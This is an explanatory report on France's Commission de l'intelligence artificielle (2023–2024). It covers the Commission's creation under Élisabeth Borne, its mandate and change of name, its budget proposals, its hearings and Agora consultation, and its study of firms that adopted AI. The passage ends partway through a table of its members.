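# France's Artificial Intelligence Commission (2023–2024): founding, mandate, change of name and working methods

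## Why the government created a committee on generative AI in September 2023

The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle was a temporary body of fifteen experts that advised the French government on artificial intelligence between September 2023 and March 2024. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne installed it on 19 September 2023 under the name comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative (generative AI committee) and gave it six months to propose changes to France's national AI strategy. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who works on innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. The Commission produced a single report with 25 recommendations, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, in March 2024. On 26 March the co-chairs discussed its conclusions at a hearing of OPECST, the parliamentary office through which deputies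 and senators jointly evaluate scientific and technological choices (*Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound, video or code when a user asks for them, usually in ordinary language. They learn statistical patterns from a very large body of existing material and use them to compute a likely output. They produce text one fragment at a time.

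The American company OpenAI brought generative AI to the general public in November 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT for free. Pradal and Rambaud, two French deputies who later ran an inquiry into the subject, credit that release with making citizens, journalists and decision-makers realise that the technology was going to spread (*Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative en matière de protection des données*, 2024). The French government already had an AI strategy, but had drawn it up without generative AI in mind.

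### The strategy that the committee was to revise

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's national AI strategy in March 2018, based on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of the National Assembly. The report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, came from a mission Villani had led for the prime minister, and it set out the problems that a public policy on AI would have to tackle. The strategy had four strands: AI research and higher education, open data, support for the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes, gives the fullest account of what became of these plans.

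In practice, the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, was a research policy. It funded four interdisciplinary institutes, with 150 research chairs in total, and the Jean Zay supercomputer, which opened in 2019. The state planned to spend about €1.5 billion and committed a little under €1.3 billion. The balance between the strands shifted considerably during those years.

| First phase, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
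|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, doctorates excepted | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research took almost half of the commitments. The economic strand got less than a third of what the government had planned for it, and the teaching strand got nothing. The Cour des comptes gives these figures as approximations because the administrations in charge had kept no rigorous record of the spending and had great difficulty reconstructing one.

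The government announced the second phase in November 2021, this time with the main aim of spreading AI through the economy. The package was worth €2.1 billion, including €1.5 billion of state money. Nobody had evaluated the first phase as a whole before the second began. Budget constraints then cut the state's share to €1.055 billion for 2023 to 2025, about a third less than announced, and most of the schemes started only in 2023 or later. Despite the aim of spreading AI through the economy, research and higher education received 65% of the budget, while the one scheme devoted to helping companies adopt AI received €10 million, or 1%.

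Generative AI was not among the French government's priorities in 2021. A broad consultation of scientists for a €73 million research programme, which the state began to design late that year, did not highlight it either. The BigScience project showed that the expertise existed by producing Bloom, a language model about as good as its contemporary GPT-3. But the Cour des comptes judged that the project lacked the firm management, industrial partners and funding that might have turned it into something like ChatGPT. At the start of 2023, only one organisation in France was working on such models, and the country looked almost completely dependent on foreign technology.

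The government reacted within months by adding generative AI to the priorities of the second phase. In June 2023 it announced a call for projects to build openly shared generative AI resources and an extension of Jean Zay. It eventually budgeted €58 million for the call and €40 million for the extension. In the same month, Macron presented a wider plan at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. According to the government's *France 2030* press release (2023), the plan included €500 million for five to ten centres of AI research and training. Nine centres ended up sharing €360 million. The government was therefore already turning towards generative AI when Borne appointed her experts, but it still lacked an outside view of whether its overall strategy, which predated ChatGPT and had lost a third of its money, was still the right one.

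### The inquiries already under way

France's national digital ethics committee, the CNPEN, was studying generative AI well before September. The minister for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked it for an opinion on 20 February 2023, and on 30 June it adopted its seventh opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023). The opinion concentrates on systems that generate text. It covers their loose relation to truth, the risk that they manipulate users while nobody is answerable, people's tendency to see human qualities in them, the dominance of English in their training data and their effects on learning, as well as data protection, copyright and the environment. The committee expected a major transformation of jobs, but wrote that economic questions were beyond the scope of the opinion and needed national and international governance.

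The National Assembly's law committee set up a fact-finding mission on 3 May, days after the Italian data protection authority lifted a four-week block on ChatGPT. The two deputies in charge, Pradal and Rambaud, focused mainly on subjects within the committee's remit: personal data, civil and criminal liability, and fundamental freedoms. The Assembly's president, Braun-Pivet (2023), wanted a wider audience for the subject, and on 30 May, in *Ouverture de la 5e édition de l'Assemblée des idées*, she welcomed experts, citizens and deputies to an evening debate entitled "Artificial intelligence: are we ready?" In June, the minister Barrot told the Assembly, in answer to a question from the deputy Portarrieu (2023), that Pradal's report would be sure to inform the government's decisions. The report appeared on 14 February 2024, a month before the Commission's own.

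In July 2023, the governing boards of both houses of Parliament also asked OPECST for a study, making the referral at the same time. In OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), its chairman, Stéphane Piednoir, described this procedure as rare. The resulting report by a deputy and two senators, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), ranges widely, from the history of neural networks and the chip supply chain to copyright, employment, existential risk and other countries' AI policies. They filed it at the end of November 2024, more than eight months after the Commission had finished.

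None of these three inquiries had the job of rewriting the national strategy, which left a role for a prime minister's expert group. It could consider growth, employment and industrial policy together, subjects that the ethics committee had set aside and the law committee had no reason to cover. It could report while the government still had decisions to make, and it could advise every ministry at once. No one in the existing set-up was well placed to do that. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies involved in running the first phase, and the national coordinator for AI worked from a directorate of the economy ministry with little more than one deputy.

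The strongest evidence that the government needed outside advice comes from hearings held by the deputies Pradal and Rambaud. Companies told them that generative AI would transform the economy, while government departments were waiting to see. Except for the CNIL, the data protection authority, the public bodies they consulted showed little enthusiasm, gave rather conventional answers and had only begun to think about the effects. The prime minister was therefore unlikely to learn much about those effects from her own administration in 2023.

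The need for outside advice was not quite a reason to create a new committee, because the national coordinator already relied heavily on senior experts. The Cour des comptes had also published an evaluation of the research strand of the national AI strategy in April 2023. It urged the state to agree on objectives and indicators for its AI policy, which the state did only in 2024. The new committee probably differed from these existing sources of advice less in its knowledge than in its position, since it had a public request from the head of government with a deadline.

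### From the employers' meeting to Matignon

Borne made the promise on 28 August 2023 at the Rencontre des entrepreneurs de France, the annual gathering of Medef, the country's main employers' federation. Medef's *Revivez les temps forts de #LaREF23* (2023) quotes her as announcing a "conseil stratégique de l'intelligence artificielle" (strategic council on artificial intelligence). The word "generative" was added later. She made the announcement in a single remark during an interview that otherwise dealt with taxes, wages, jobs and growth.

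A few hours afterwards, Barrot joined a debate on AI at the same event. He said the absolute priority was for France to have its own generative AI tools in the coming months, and he thought the country had plenty of the data, computing power and talent needed to build them. He also put technology ahead of rules, arguing that whoever dominates the technology will later dominate the standards. Two of his fellow panellists, Luc Julia and Arthur Mensch, joined the generative AI committee three weeks later.

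Few French employers shared the enthusiasm on stage. Batinfo's *The urgency to take the AI train*, which covered the meeting, reported a survey of about a thousand business leaders by the polling firm OpinionWay, carried out in late July and early August. Asked whether generative AI was more of an opportunity or a threat for their company, 10% chose opportunity and 18% threat, while 64% expected no impact. "We are late," said Alain Di Crescenzo, president of CCI France, the network of chambers of commerce that had commissioned the survey. The government had reason to worry that so many companies expected no impact, because spreading AI through the economy was the main aim of the second phase of its AI strategy.

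On Tuesday 19 September Borne installed the committee at the Hôtel de Matignon, the prime minister's official residence. Her office's press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), presents this as the fulfilment of her promise of 28 August. Matignon argued that AI had recently entered everyday life and raised many questions about ethics, the economy, productivity, work, the organisation of companies and the industrial and digital sovereignty of states. It put the most emphasis on the last of these, saying the upheavals under way proved that the battle for sovereignty depended on mastering these algorithms. The government wanted to train more people, invest in French innovation and regulate against abuses, and it wanted the committee to make concrete proposals for adapting the strategy.

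In this justification, Matignon wrote about artificial intelligence in general and hardly mentioned generative AI, except in the committee's name and the descriptions of two members. It credited the first phase of the strategy with creating a world-class industry but did not mention the second phase, which was then in progress. The press release alone does not make clear why such a successful strategy needed fifteen experts to adapt it. The Cour des comptes gave a much more mixed verdict on the first phase, finding real progress in research but much less in the economy and in public services.

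The Ministère de la Culture (2023) was more specific about the cause. Its announcement of the committee's installation cited the public release of large language models such as ChatGPT and rapid progress in deepfakes and voice cloning. It also referred to "industrial and cultural" sovereignty, where Matignon had written "industrial and digital". The ministry set up its own group on AI in the cultural sector, which made culture the only field in which the committee had a specialised partner from the start. The group's five experts were to study creation and access to culture, copyright, the reliability of information, the promotion of French and French-language works, and creative jobs, and to report within the same six months. One of them, the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun, also sat on the generative AI committee and was to bring the group's work to it.

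The two co-chairs discussed different subjects in their statements for the press release. Bouverot described the members, who she said had very varied French and international experience in technological, economic, social, cultural and regulatory matters. She said this diversity and the combination of their views would enable the committee to make its recommendations, but she did not name a problem for it to solve first.

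Aghion, an economist, said the committee would analyse AI's effects on the economy, employment, growth and the fight against inequality. He asked how AI could stimulate employment and how France could encourage social mobility and growth. He then turned to industrial policy and asked how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment, which was the closest either co-chair came to Matignon's theme of sovereignty. Regulation came up only in Bouverot's list of the members' backgrounds. Neither co-chair mentioned ethics, the first item on Matignon's list of questions.

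## The mandate, the timetable and the change of name

In the September 2023 press release, Borne's office described the committee's task in one sentence, asking for "propositions concrètes" (concrete proposals). Just before that sentence, it listed three aims for the government itself ("we must"), which were to develop more talent in France through training, to invest, and to suit regulation to different sectors. These aims were not an agenda for the committee, but its members got no other guidance in the press release on which parts of the strategy needed work.

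The Ministère de la Culture linked the aims more closely to the committee. It repeated all three in shorter form, omitting the reference to different sectors, then wrote that Borne had installed the committee to adapt the strategy.

The Commission's formal instructions are in its mission letter (lettre de mission), in which a French minister or prime minister tells an appointed group what to do and by when. The Commission reproduced the letter as an image at the end of its March 2024 report. The table of contents of the English edition, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), misleadingly lists it as a "Letter of intent", which is a document setting out what its sender plans to do.

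Besides the letter, the sources for the wording of the mandate are Matignon's press release and the Commission's own summary of its task, which CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, repeats in English. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, the Commission had to put forward "operational, realistic and ambitious proposals" based on a long-term, global and objective vision. These terms are more demanding than Matignon's "concrete". A ministry could start work on an operational proposal, and a realistic one had to be affordable, though "ambitious" left room for large sums. Neither formulation set a budget or confined the proposals to generative AI.

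### Advice without powers

Matignon brought the experts together to help inform the government's decisions ("éclairer les décisions du Gouvernement"). The Commission could study, consult and recommend, but it could not make rules, spend public money on its proposals or oblige a minister to do anything. Matignon did not promise in the press release that the government would follow the advice, or even reply to it.

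Most of the Commission's later proposals needed a decision by somebody else, and often by several people. The Commission wanted the state to modernise the mandate and board of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to abolish some of the prior authorisations that researchers and companies need for health data, and to shorten response times. The CNIL is independent and its powers are set by legislation, so a minister who supported these changes would still have had to take them to Parliament. Parliament would also have had to approve the proposed tax credit for training AI models and the suggested change to the tax rules on life insurance, which was meant to direct more savings into innovation. The proposed World AI Organization depended on other governments.

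The Commission dealt with this limit by assigning each of its 25 recommendations to a lead ministry. A table at the end of the French edition lists these ministries and the cost of each recommendation over five years, about €27 billion in all. (The English table repeats recommendation 18 in place of recommendation 19, so the French one is safer to use.) Being named did not commit a ministry to anything, but it told the government whom to ask and made it harder for a recommendation to be dropped because each department had left it to another. That was a real danger because so many bodies helped run the policy.

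### How the report answered the mandate

The Commission directly met two of Matignon's three aims, training and investment. For training, it proposed an immediate nationwide plan that went well beyond the "talent" Matignon had mentioned. The plan included public debates in everyday places, "AI cafés" where people could try the technology, an awareness course for all civil servants, and degrees that combine AI with law or biology. For investment, it proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, more computing power on French soil, and better pay and double the specialised resources for public AI research.

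The Commission's answer departs most from the request on regulation. Matignon had wanted sector rules to protect against abuses. The Commission did want more control of AI in some respects: an international body that would set binding standards, a stronger French capacity to evaluate AI systems, and action against dominant companies. But several of its proposals for France would loosen rules, including the changes to health data authorisations and an "AI exception" to free public researchers from administrative constraints. When the co-chairs appeared before OPECST, Senator Sonia de La Provôté told them that their report seemed to treat protection in health care as a brake, and argued that it would be less of a brake if France prepared for the ethical and legal problems in advance.

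The Commission also addressed the public, which the government had not asked it to do in September. The first main part of its report devotes 39 pages to twelve questions that a member of the public might ask, such as whether AI concerns them, whether they should be afraid of it, and whether it will create or destroy jobs. The 57-page action plan follows. Bouverot told OPECST that the Commission had designed the report to teach as well as to recommend, so that people could read it in different ways. The members evidently thought that a national strategy would fail if the public did not understand it, and they warned of "mass rejection" if AI did not give citizens and workers more power.

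Some of those pages cover the effects of AI on employment and growth, which Aghion had promised at the start to analyse. The Commission carried out a new study of a large sample of French firms, supplied by the national statistics office, Insee. Aghion reported that, looking back over three or four years, the firms that had adopted AI had created more jobs than they had cut. However, firms that used it for administration or marketing seemed to have reduced their staff in those areas. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about generative AI, because Aghion was speaking in early 2024 and most of the adoption in the study must have come before ChatGPT.

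Aghion reasoned that if AI boosted the economy about as much as electricity or information technology had, annual growth might rise by about one percentage point for ten years. The Commission estimated the gain in GDP after a decade at between €250 billion and €420 billion. It expected this boost to growth to end once the whole economy had adopted AI. AI might also raise growth permanently by speeding up innovation, but the Commission considered this second effect uncertain.

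### The price of the plan

The Commission put the cost at €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, or 0.3% of total public spending. The €25 billion total is rounder and slightly lower than the sum of the individual recommendations. The main dispute at the OPECST hearing was whether it was "realistic", as the mandate required.

Aghion compared the Commission's proposed spending with about €3 billion of public money over the previous eight years, which implies a roughly thirteenfold rise in annual spending. The real increase would probably have been larger, because spending in both phases of the strategy had fallen short of the sums announced. Figures from the Cour des comptes add up to about €2.3 billion over eight years, and the Commission's plan would have multiplied that annual average by seventeen.

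Senator Christine Lavarde, who co-chaired the hearing, asked whether the public finances could support this spending. She said members of Medef had singled out the same amount when they discussed the report that morning. Aghion replied that public spending was already going to increase by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government could pay for AI by choosing which spending would grow faster, without cutting anything. He also cited the argument of Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, that governments should treat investment differently from running costs. Investment in AI, Aghion said, would produce growth that would later help repay the debt.

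That argument depends on the growth forecast, which rests largely on an analogy. Aghion himself said that information technology lifted American growth in the late 1990s, but that stagnation followed once a few giant companies had begun to keep innovative newcomers out of the market. The same could happen with AI, he said, unless competition policy changed. Another senator, David Ros, pointed out that the government had just announced budget cuts, notably in research and higher education. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou wondered whether €25 billion would be enough to compete with the American technology companies, when OpenAI alone was valued at more than €100 billion.

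The Commission proposed that France support an International Fund for Public Interest AI, which would pay for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in areas like health and the environment. The fund's total budget would be €500 million a year, or €2.5 billion over the five years of the plan. France's share would depend on which other countries joined, and the Commission had no means of bringing them in. When Bouverot presented the seven recommendations that the co-chairs considered most important, she ended with the diplomatic initiative and mentioned that France was to host the next world AI summit, which might provide an opportunity to bring other countries in.

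### From "comité" to "Commission"

Between September 2023 and March 2024, the body's name changed from "comité" to "Commission" and dropped the word "générative". The dated texts show that neither label was ever firmly fixed.

| Date | Text or occasion | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | Borne's promise at the Medef meeting | conseil stratégique de l'intelligence artificielle |
| 19 September 2023 | Matignon, heading and list of members | comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative |
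| 19 September 2023 | Matignon, titles of the two co-chairs | comité de l'IA |
| September 2023 | Ministère de la Culture | Comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative; comité interministériel |
| March 2024 | The Commission's report | Commission de l'intelligence artificielle |
| 26 March 2024 | OPECST hearing | Commission de l'intelligence artificielle |

The word "générative" was already missing from part of the first press release, where Bouverot and Aghion both appear below their statements as co-chairs of the "comité de l'IA". This may only be an abbreviation, but it shows that people close to the committee could drop the word on its first day without feeling that they were describing a different body.

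The word "commission" also appeared early, but only as a common noun. An article on the launch in *Acteurs publics*, a publication about public administration, describes Borne installing "une commission d'experts" on the evening of 19 September. The association OpenDataFrance reposted the opening of the article under the headline *Le gouvernement crée un comité d'experts*. The two words were evidently interchangeable, so a mention of a "commission" in a text from the autumn of 2023 does not necessarily mean that the official name had changed.

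By March 2024 the new name was official, and people had begun using it retroactively. Bouverot told the members of OPECST that the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle had been formed in September 2023, and Lavarde also spoke of a Commission that the former prime minister had installed that month. CASD likewise writes that Borne announced the creation of the "Artificial Intelligence Commission". The earlier name does not appear in any of these texts. The change therefore happened during the six months before the Commission delivered its report. The government appears to have published neither an act making the change nor a reason for it.

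The most likely explanation for the change of name is that the first name was too narrow for the job, though this is an inference. The experts had to adapt a strategy that covered all of AI, from research to public services, and their report has the same breadth. Generative AI appears in three of the nine headings of the introduction, where the Commission explains what has changed and how the technology works. After that, it appears in only one of the twelve questions to the public (whether there is a financial bubble in generative AI), and it is absent from the headings of the action plan and the six main lines of action. On this reading, the mandate did not widen along the way, and the later name simply described the committee's work better than the first, which came from the event that had alarmed the government.

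This does not explain why "comité" became "Commission". French governments use both words for advisory bodies, and the change brought no new powers. "Commission" may simply have sounded weightier. There is no evidence that the change was connected to Borne's departure in January 2024, which fell within the same six months.

Even the later name was not used consistently. The Mairie de Paris's *L'IA et la propriété intellectuelle* (2024) lists Alexandra Bensamoun as a member of the "Commission interministérielle de l'IA" among the speakers at a hearing on AI and intellectual property, held by a deputy mayor of Paris on 6 June 2024. The adjective had also appeared in the culture ministry's "comité interministériel" the previous September. It is easy to misunderstand, because an interministerial body normally brings together representatives of several ministries, and Matignon's list does not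 present any of the fifteen experts in that role. The word fits only in the sense that their advice concerned many ministries.

### Delivery and afterwards

The Commission submitted its report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, six days before the end of the six months that began with its installation. It met this deadline even though Gabriel Attal had replaced Borne, the prime minister who appointed it, in January. At the parliamentary hearing on 26 March, OPECST's chairman, Piednoir, described adapting the national strategy as precisely the mandate that the government had given the Commission. His description is close to Matignon's original sentence and again does not restrict the mandate to generative AI.

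Macron later made Bouverot his special envoy for the international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. As an envoy she had to negotiate with other governments and organisations, which the Commission had never been able to do. Parts of the Commission's report reappeared on the summit's agenda, whose five themes included AI in the public interest and the global governance of AI. On 5 February she appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, where her recent comments about a €2.5 billion foundation for AI in the public interest came up in the opening remarks. The Commission had proposed a fund that would have received the same amount over five years. Its purpose was also the same, so the foundation appears to derive from that proposal, though the matching figures could be a coincidence.

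The advisory role passed to a standing body, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (council on AI and digital affairs), which Bouverot co-chairs with Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency. Its remit is wider than the Commission's. The council presents choices about technology as political and social ones, citing where to host data, what children should do online and how to train people for future jobs. It promises analysis, freedom of thought and "propositions concrètes" (concrete proposals), a phrase Matignon had also used in 2023.

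There is no sign of a formal link between the Commission and the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. The council's name suggests a closer relationship with the Conseil national du numérique, the existing advisory council on digital affairs, whose president, Gilles Babinet, was one of the Commission's fifteen members. Of those fifteen, only Bouverot is among the new council's seventeen members. Some of the others took part in the parallel inquiries of 2023 and 2024: the economist Antonin Bergeaud belonged to the culture ministry's group on AI, and Senator Patrick Chaize co-wrote OPECST's report on generative AI. Chaize is one of four sitting members of Parliament on the council, whereas the Commission had none.

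## How the Commission worked: plenaries, hearings and public consultation

The Commission had just under six months to do its work. In the three-page method chapter of its report, it wrote that it had freely set its own programme and organisation within its mission, and that it had reached its conclusions independently of the government and Parliament. Bouverot added a few details at the OPECST hearing.

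### Plenaries and rapporteurs

The fifteen members met weekly in plenary with fifteen rapporteurs who assisted them. According to Bouverot, they met on Fridays at the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris. The Commission counted 23 plenaries and wrote that it had formed its convictions between September and February. Exactly 23 Fridays fell between its installation and the end of February 2024, so it either met every week, including over the Christmas holidays, or held some of the plenaries in early March.

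The Commission said its members had debated, among other questions, how far France should build its own AI or rely on foreign technology, how much to trust private companies, how to balance data protection against access to data, and whether open access to powerful models does more good than harm. They also discussed whether the state should support AI in particular or innovation in general. The Commission noted that governments are bad at guessing which innovations will succeed, which favours general support. But AI depends on data, computing power and rare skills, which may justify targeted help. It concluded that France should aim to lead in a few parts of the industry and stop trying to catch up with the pioneers in every part.

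The method chapter lists the rapporteurs, beginning with the two general rapporteurs, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, but does not include their employers or tasks. In French expert groups, rapporteurs usually gather evidence, prepare meetings and draft text. The Commission treated its rapporteurs as experts in their own right who, like the members, served in a personal capacity.

A chart in the same chapter counts the people with expertise in each of five fields: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. Each field has between 22 and 25 people, so the chart must include the rapporteurs. The five figures add up to 118, an average of almost four fields for each of the thirty people, so the chart counts expertise too broadly to show much about where the group was strong or weak.

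### Some 600 hearings

The Commission's list of key figures gives 600 hearings, but the introduction to its report mentions hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders. Bouverot also told OPECST that the Commission had heard more than 600 people. The figure therefore probably counts people, several of whom may have attended the same session.

The distinction makes a large difference to the workload. The Commission had 176 days, or about 25 weeks, between its installation and the delivery of its report, so 600 separate hearings would have meant about 24 a week. Holding them all in plenary would have meant 26 every Friday, which at half an hour each would have taken thirteen hours and left no time for discussion. Even with three people at each session, the Commission would have needed 200 sessions, or eight a week.

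Judging by the numbers, most hearings probably took place outside the plenaries. The rapporteurs more likely held them, alone or with a few members, and reported back. Each rapporteur would have heard forty people, or fewer than two a week, which was manageable. Most members would then have known most of the testimony only second-hand.

The report's table of contents does not include a list of the people heard. From the total alone, readers cannot tell how the hearings were split between companies, researchers, trade unions and associations, or whether the later complaint that the Commission had not heard AI safety researchers was justified.

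The co-chairs named a few of the people and organisations they had consulted. Bouverot told OPECST that the Commission had heard the CNIL, which it wanted to reform, and had exchanged views with Cédric Villani about his 2018 report. She also recalled a recent conversation with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told her that ChatGPT's success had forced OpenAI to ask Microsoft for another supercomputer immediately. Bouverot did not say whether that conversation was one of the Commission's hearings.

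When the deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked about computer hardware, Aghion confirmed that the Commission had heard from a company that appears in the minutes as "Lite-On". Sabatou more likely meant LightOn, a French company that started with optical computing hardware and later built language models. Lite-On is a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

Another 200 contacts came from people or organisations that approached the Commission on their own initiative. Some of these may have led to hearings, so the two figures may overlap. The Commission also used the French Treasury's economic departments in the United States and Canada as sources for short boxes on American rules for recruitment software, Canadian labour disputes over automation and the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

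### The Agora consultation

From mid-December 2023 to mid-January 2024, the Commission asked people about their expectations and fears through Agora, the government's application for consulting citizens. The state's centre for citizen participation helped run the consultation, which drew 6,917 responses. The Commission rounded this up to 7,000 in its key figures.

The Commission said the main lesson of the consultation was the need for training. Most participants did not fear that AI would destroy or devalue their jobs, although women, manual workers and people in intermediate occupations were more likely to be worried. Most also struggled to describe any concrete effect of AI on their work, and many wanted to know what they could use it for. They stressed social dialogue, meaning discussion between employers and workers' representatives, more than anything except training.

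These results appear in a box in the chapter on continuing training, shortly before the Commission recommends investing in it. That does not prove that the consultation led to the recommendation, since Matignon had included training among the Commission's aims on its first day, three months before the consultation opened. The answers may still have strengthened the case for helping ordinary employees as well as specialists.

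One of the questions probably asked whether participants saw generative AI as an opportunity or a source of worry, at work and in their personal lives. The evidence is the *Synthèse de la consultation*, a summary of a later exercise by the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the government directorate that houses the same participation centre. The summary mentions this question as part of a 2023 Agora consultation on generative AI called "L'IA, quelles priorités ?" (AI: what priorities?). It does not name the organiser, but the date, platform and subject all fit the Commission's consultation.

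The later exercise, which ran from December 2025 to 12 January 2026, helped the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum) choose its priorities. It had 6,122 participants and included a very similar question.

| Participants who saw the technology as | 2023: generative AI | 2025–2026: digital technology and AI |
|---|---|---|
| an opportunity at work | about 1 in 2 | 52% |
| a personal opportunity | more than 1 in 3 | 33% |
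| a personal worry | about 1 in 3 | 37% |
| a worry at work | about 1 in 3 | 32% |

The directorate concludes that people thought much the same as two years earlier. The figures are close, but the later question covered a wider subject and different volunteers answered it, so they are weak evidence that French opinion had not changed.

Both samples were made up of volunteers rather than people drawn at random from the population. A random sample of 6,917 people would give percentages accurate to within about 1.2 points, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 1,000, but these margins don't apply to volunteers. If people who like technology are more likely to open the application, collecting ten times as many answers won't remove that bias.

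CIANum's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* warns of a "community bias" in its own results. Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of participants, manual workers 0.4% and farm workers 0.25%. It adds that digital exclusion still affects 31.5% of the French population, and that future discussions therefore cannot take place only online.

The mix of participants can affect a consultation's results. In the later consultation, 44% of participants expressed enthusiasm. Senior managers made up 45% of participants and were about 15 points more enthusiastic than other occupations. If they had made up only a fifth, the same pattern of answers would have put overall enthusiasm at roughly 40%. This correction works only for characteristics that the organisers recorded, and it cannot remove the effect of an interest in AI that led people to answer.

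Some groups were also too small to support general claims. Manual workers made up 0.4% of participants, or about 24 volunteers, yet the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique reports that manual workers saw AI and digital technology as a worry at work but, "paradoxically", as a personal opportunity.

A self-selected consultation is better for identifying people's concerns than for measuring how common they are. In the 2025–2026 consultation, participants could add their own answer when asked what feelings the technology aroused. About one in five of the 949 contributions raised ecological fears, which were not among the ready-made answers. The participation centre sorted the open answers with an experimental AI assistant, and staff checked the result. Similarly, the difficulty Agora participants had in describing how AI affected their work was useful information for the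 Commission, regardless of the exact percentage who reported it.

The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that the participants in its Agora consultation were not fully representative and that more men than women had answered. For statements about the French population as a whole, it used opinion polls with representative samples. One of these, by the polling firm Ipsos, found that 55% of French people said they were familiar with ChatGPT a year after its release. The poll had only 1,000 respondents, but it is a much better guide to national opinion than the 6,917 Agora responses.

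### A study of firms that adopted AI

The Commission also produced its own evidence, most notably the study of French firms that Aghion presented to OPECST. Using data from an annual Insee survey, the Commission took firms that had not yet adopted AI in 2018 and compared how employment changed between 2016 and 2021 in the 321 that adopted it between 2018 and 2020 and the 897 that did not.

The Commission compared how employment changed over time in firms that adopted AI and firms that did not, rather than the size of their workforces, because adopters may already have been larger or more successful. Employment had followed a similar trend in both groups before adoption and then rose more in the firms with AI, which makes AI a plausible cause. Most of the difference came from creating new jobs rather than keeping existing ones, and the effect was comparable for men and women. The decline that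 Aghion mentioned in firms using AI for administration or marketing was in "intermediate" administrative and commercial occupations, the level between clerical staff and managers.

The design does not rule out other causes. A company that expects to grow may hire people and buy AI in the same year, and its earlier growth would not reveal this. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period and may have affected the two groups differently. Aghion spoke of three or four years of hindsight, but the published series ends in 2021, only a year after the last firms in the study adopted AI.

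The most important limitation, which the Commission itself raised, is that firms with AI may gain by taking customers from competitors without it, which then cut jobs. If some of those competitors were among the 897 other firms in the comparison, their losses would also make the effect of AI look better than it was.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the Commission turned to other research. A study of American firms had linked AI adoption to higher employment across entire sectors. The International Labour Organization (ILO) had estimated that AI could assist people in 13.4% of the world's jobs and automate 5.1%. The Commission concluded that AI should increase the number of jobs overall. The ILO estimate gives only limited support to that conclusion, because helping someone do a job does not create another one. The Commission's second recommendation was to invest in more research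 on AI and employment, which suggests that it still considered the question open.

The economist Antonin Bergeaud made further calculations for the Commission, comparing how far AI could take over the tasks in each artistic occupation with how far it could complement the person doing them. The Commission used the results to argue for training creative workers in AI, which became recommendation 8.

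Bergeaud and Simon Bunel, one of the rapporteurs, had both written research with Aghion before. Bunel's earlier paper with Aghion used French data to study how industrial machinery affected employment. The Commission heard hundreds of people, but much of its new economic evidence came from a small circle of economists who already knew one another's work, so the number of hearings is a poor measure of how widely it had tested its economic case. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the Commission presented its findings alongside studies from other countries.

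### A "majority consensus"

Only the fifteen members approved the report. The Commission wrote that they had given their "general approval" to the text and its recommendations, which represented "a majority consensus". The phrase is odd because eight votes out of fifteen make a majority, whereas consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a decision. It most naturally means that most members supported the plan as a whole and the others were willing to let it appear in the Commission's name. It does not mean that all fifteen agreed with each of the 25 recommendations.

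When the report says "Our Commission considers", the view could be that of fifteen members or of eight, and the method chapter gives no voting figures. This makes it hard to tell how much agreement lay behind the Commission's position on open models. The report's introduction presents the issue as a real dilemma, because open access makes misuse easier but also helps people find defences and improve the systems. A later chapter concludes that open foundation models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones.

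The table of contents has no section for separate opinions either, and neither co-chair mentioned a disagreement among members when they appeared before OPECST. Members may have objected publicly elsewhere. The Commission credited its "open, adversarial discussions" with making the plan more balanced, so members presumably did disagree.

According to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, OPECST's reports must lead to the widest possible scientific consensus. The Commission could not have relied on scientific consensus alone, because many of its choices were political. Research can help estimate what a tax credit for training AI models would achieve, but it cannot settle whether France should spend the money on that or on something else.

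The co-chairs were more open about what the Commission had failed to cover. When Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether its plans were compatible with limits on energy, water and rare earths, Bouverot said the members regretted not having dealt better with AI's environmental impact, and that little data was available. The Commission's report has a two-page chapter and one recommendation on the subject. Aghion thought the subject probably needed its own report.

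## Who sat on the Commission and the dispute over its independence

None of the Commission's fifteen experts held a post connected with the environment, which matches the gap on that subject. Two thirds came from companies, universities and public research. Matignon announced their names and posts on 19 September 2023, and the same fifteen names appear in the March 2024 report.

| Field | Members and their posts in September 2023 | Number |
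|---|---|---|
| Companies | Joëlle Barral (scientific director at Google), Nozha Boujemaa (digital trust officer at Decathlon, a sports retailer), Bernard Charlès (chief executive of Dassault Systèmes, an industrial software company), Yann LeCun (chief AI scientist at Meta), Arthur Mensch (founder of Mistral, a French developer of language models) | 5 |
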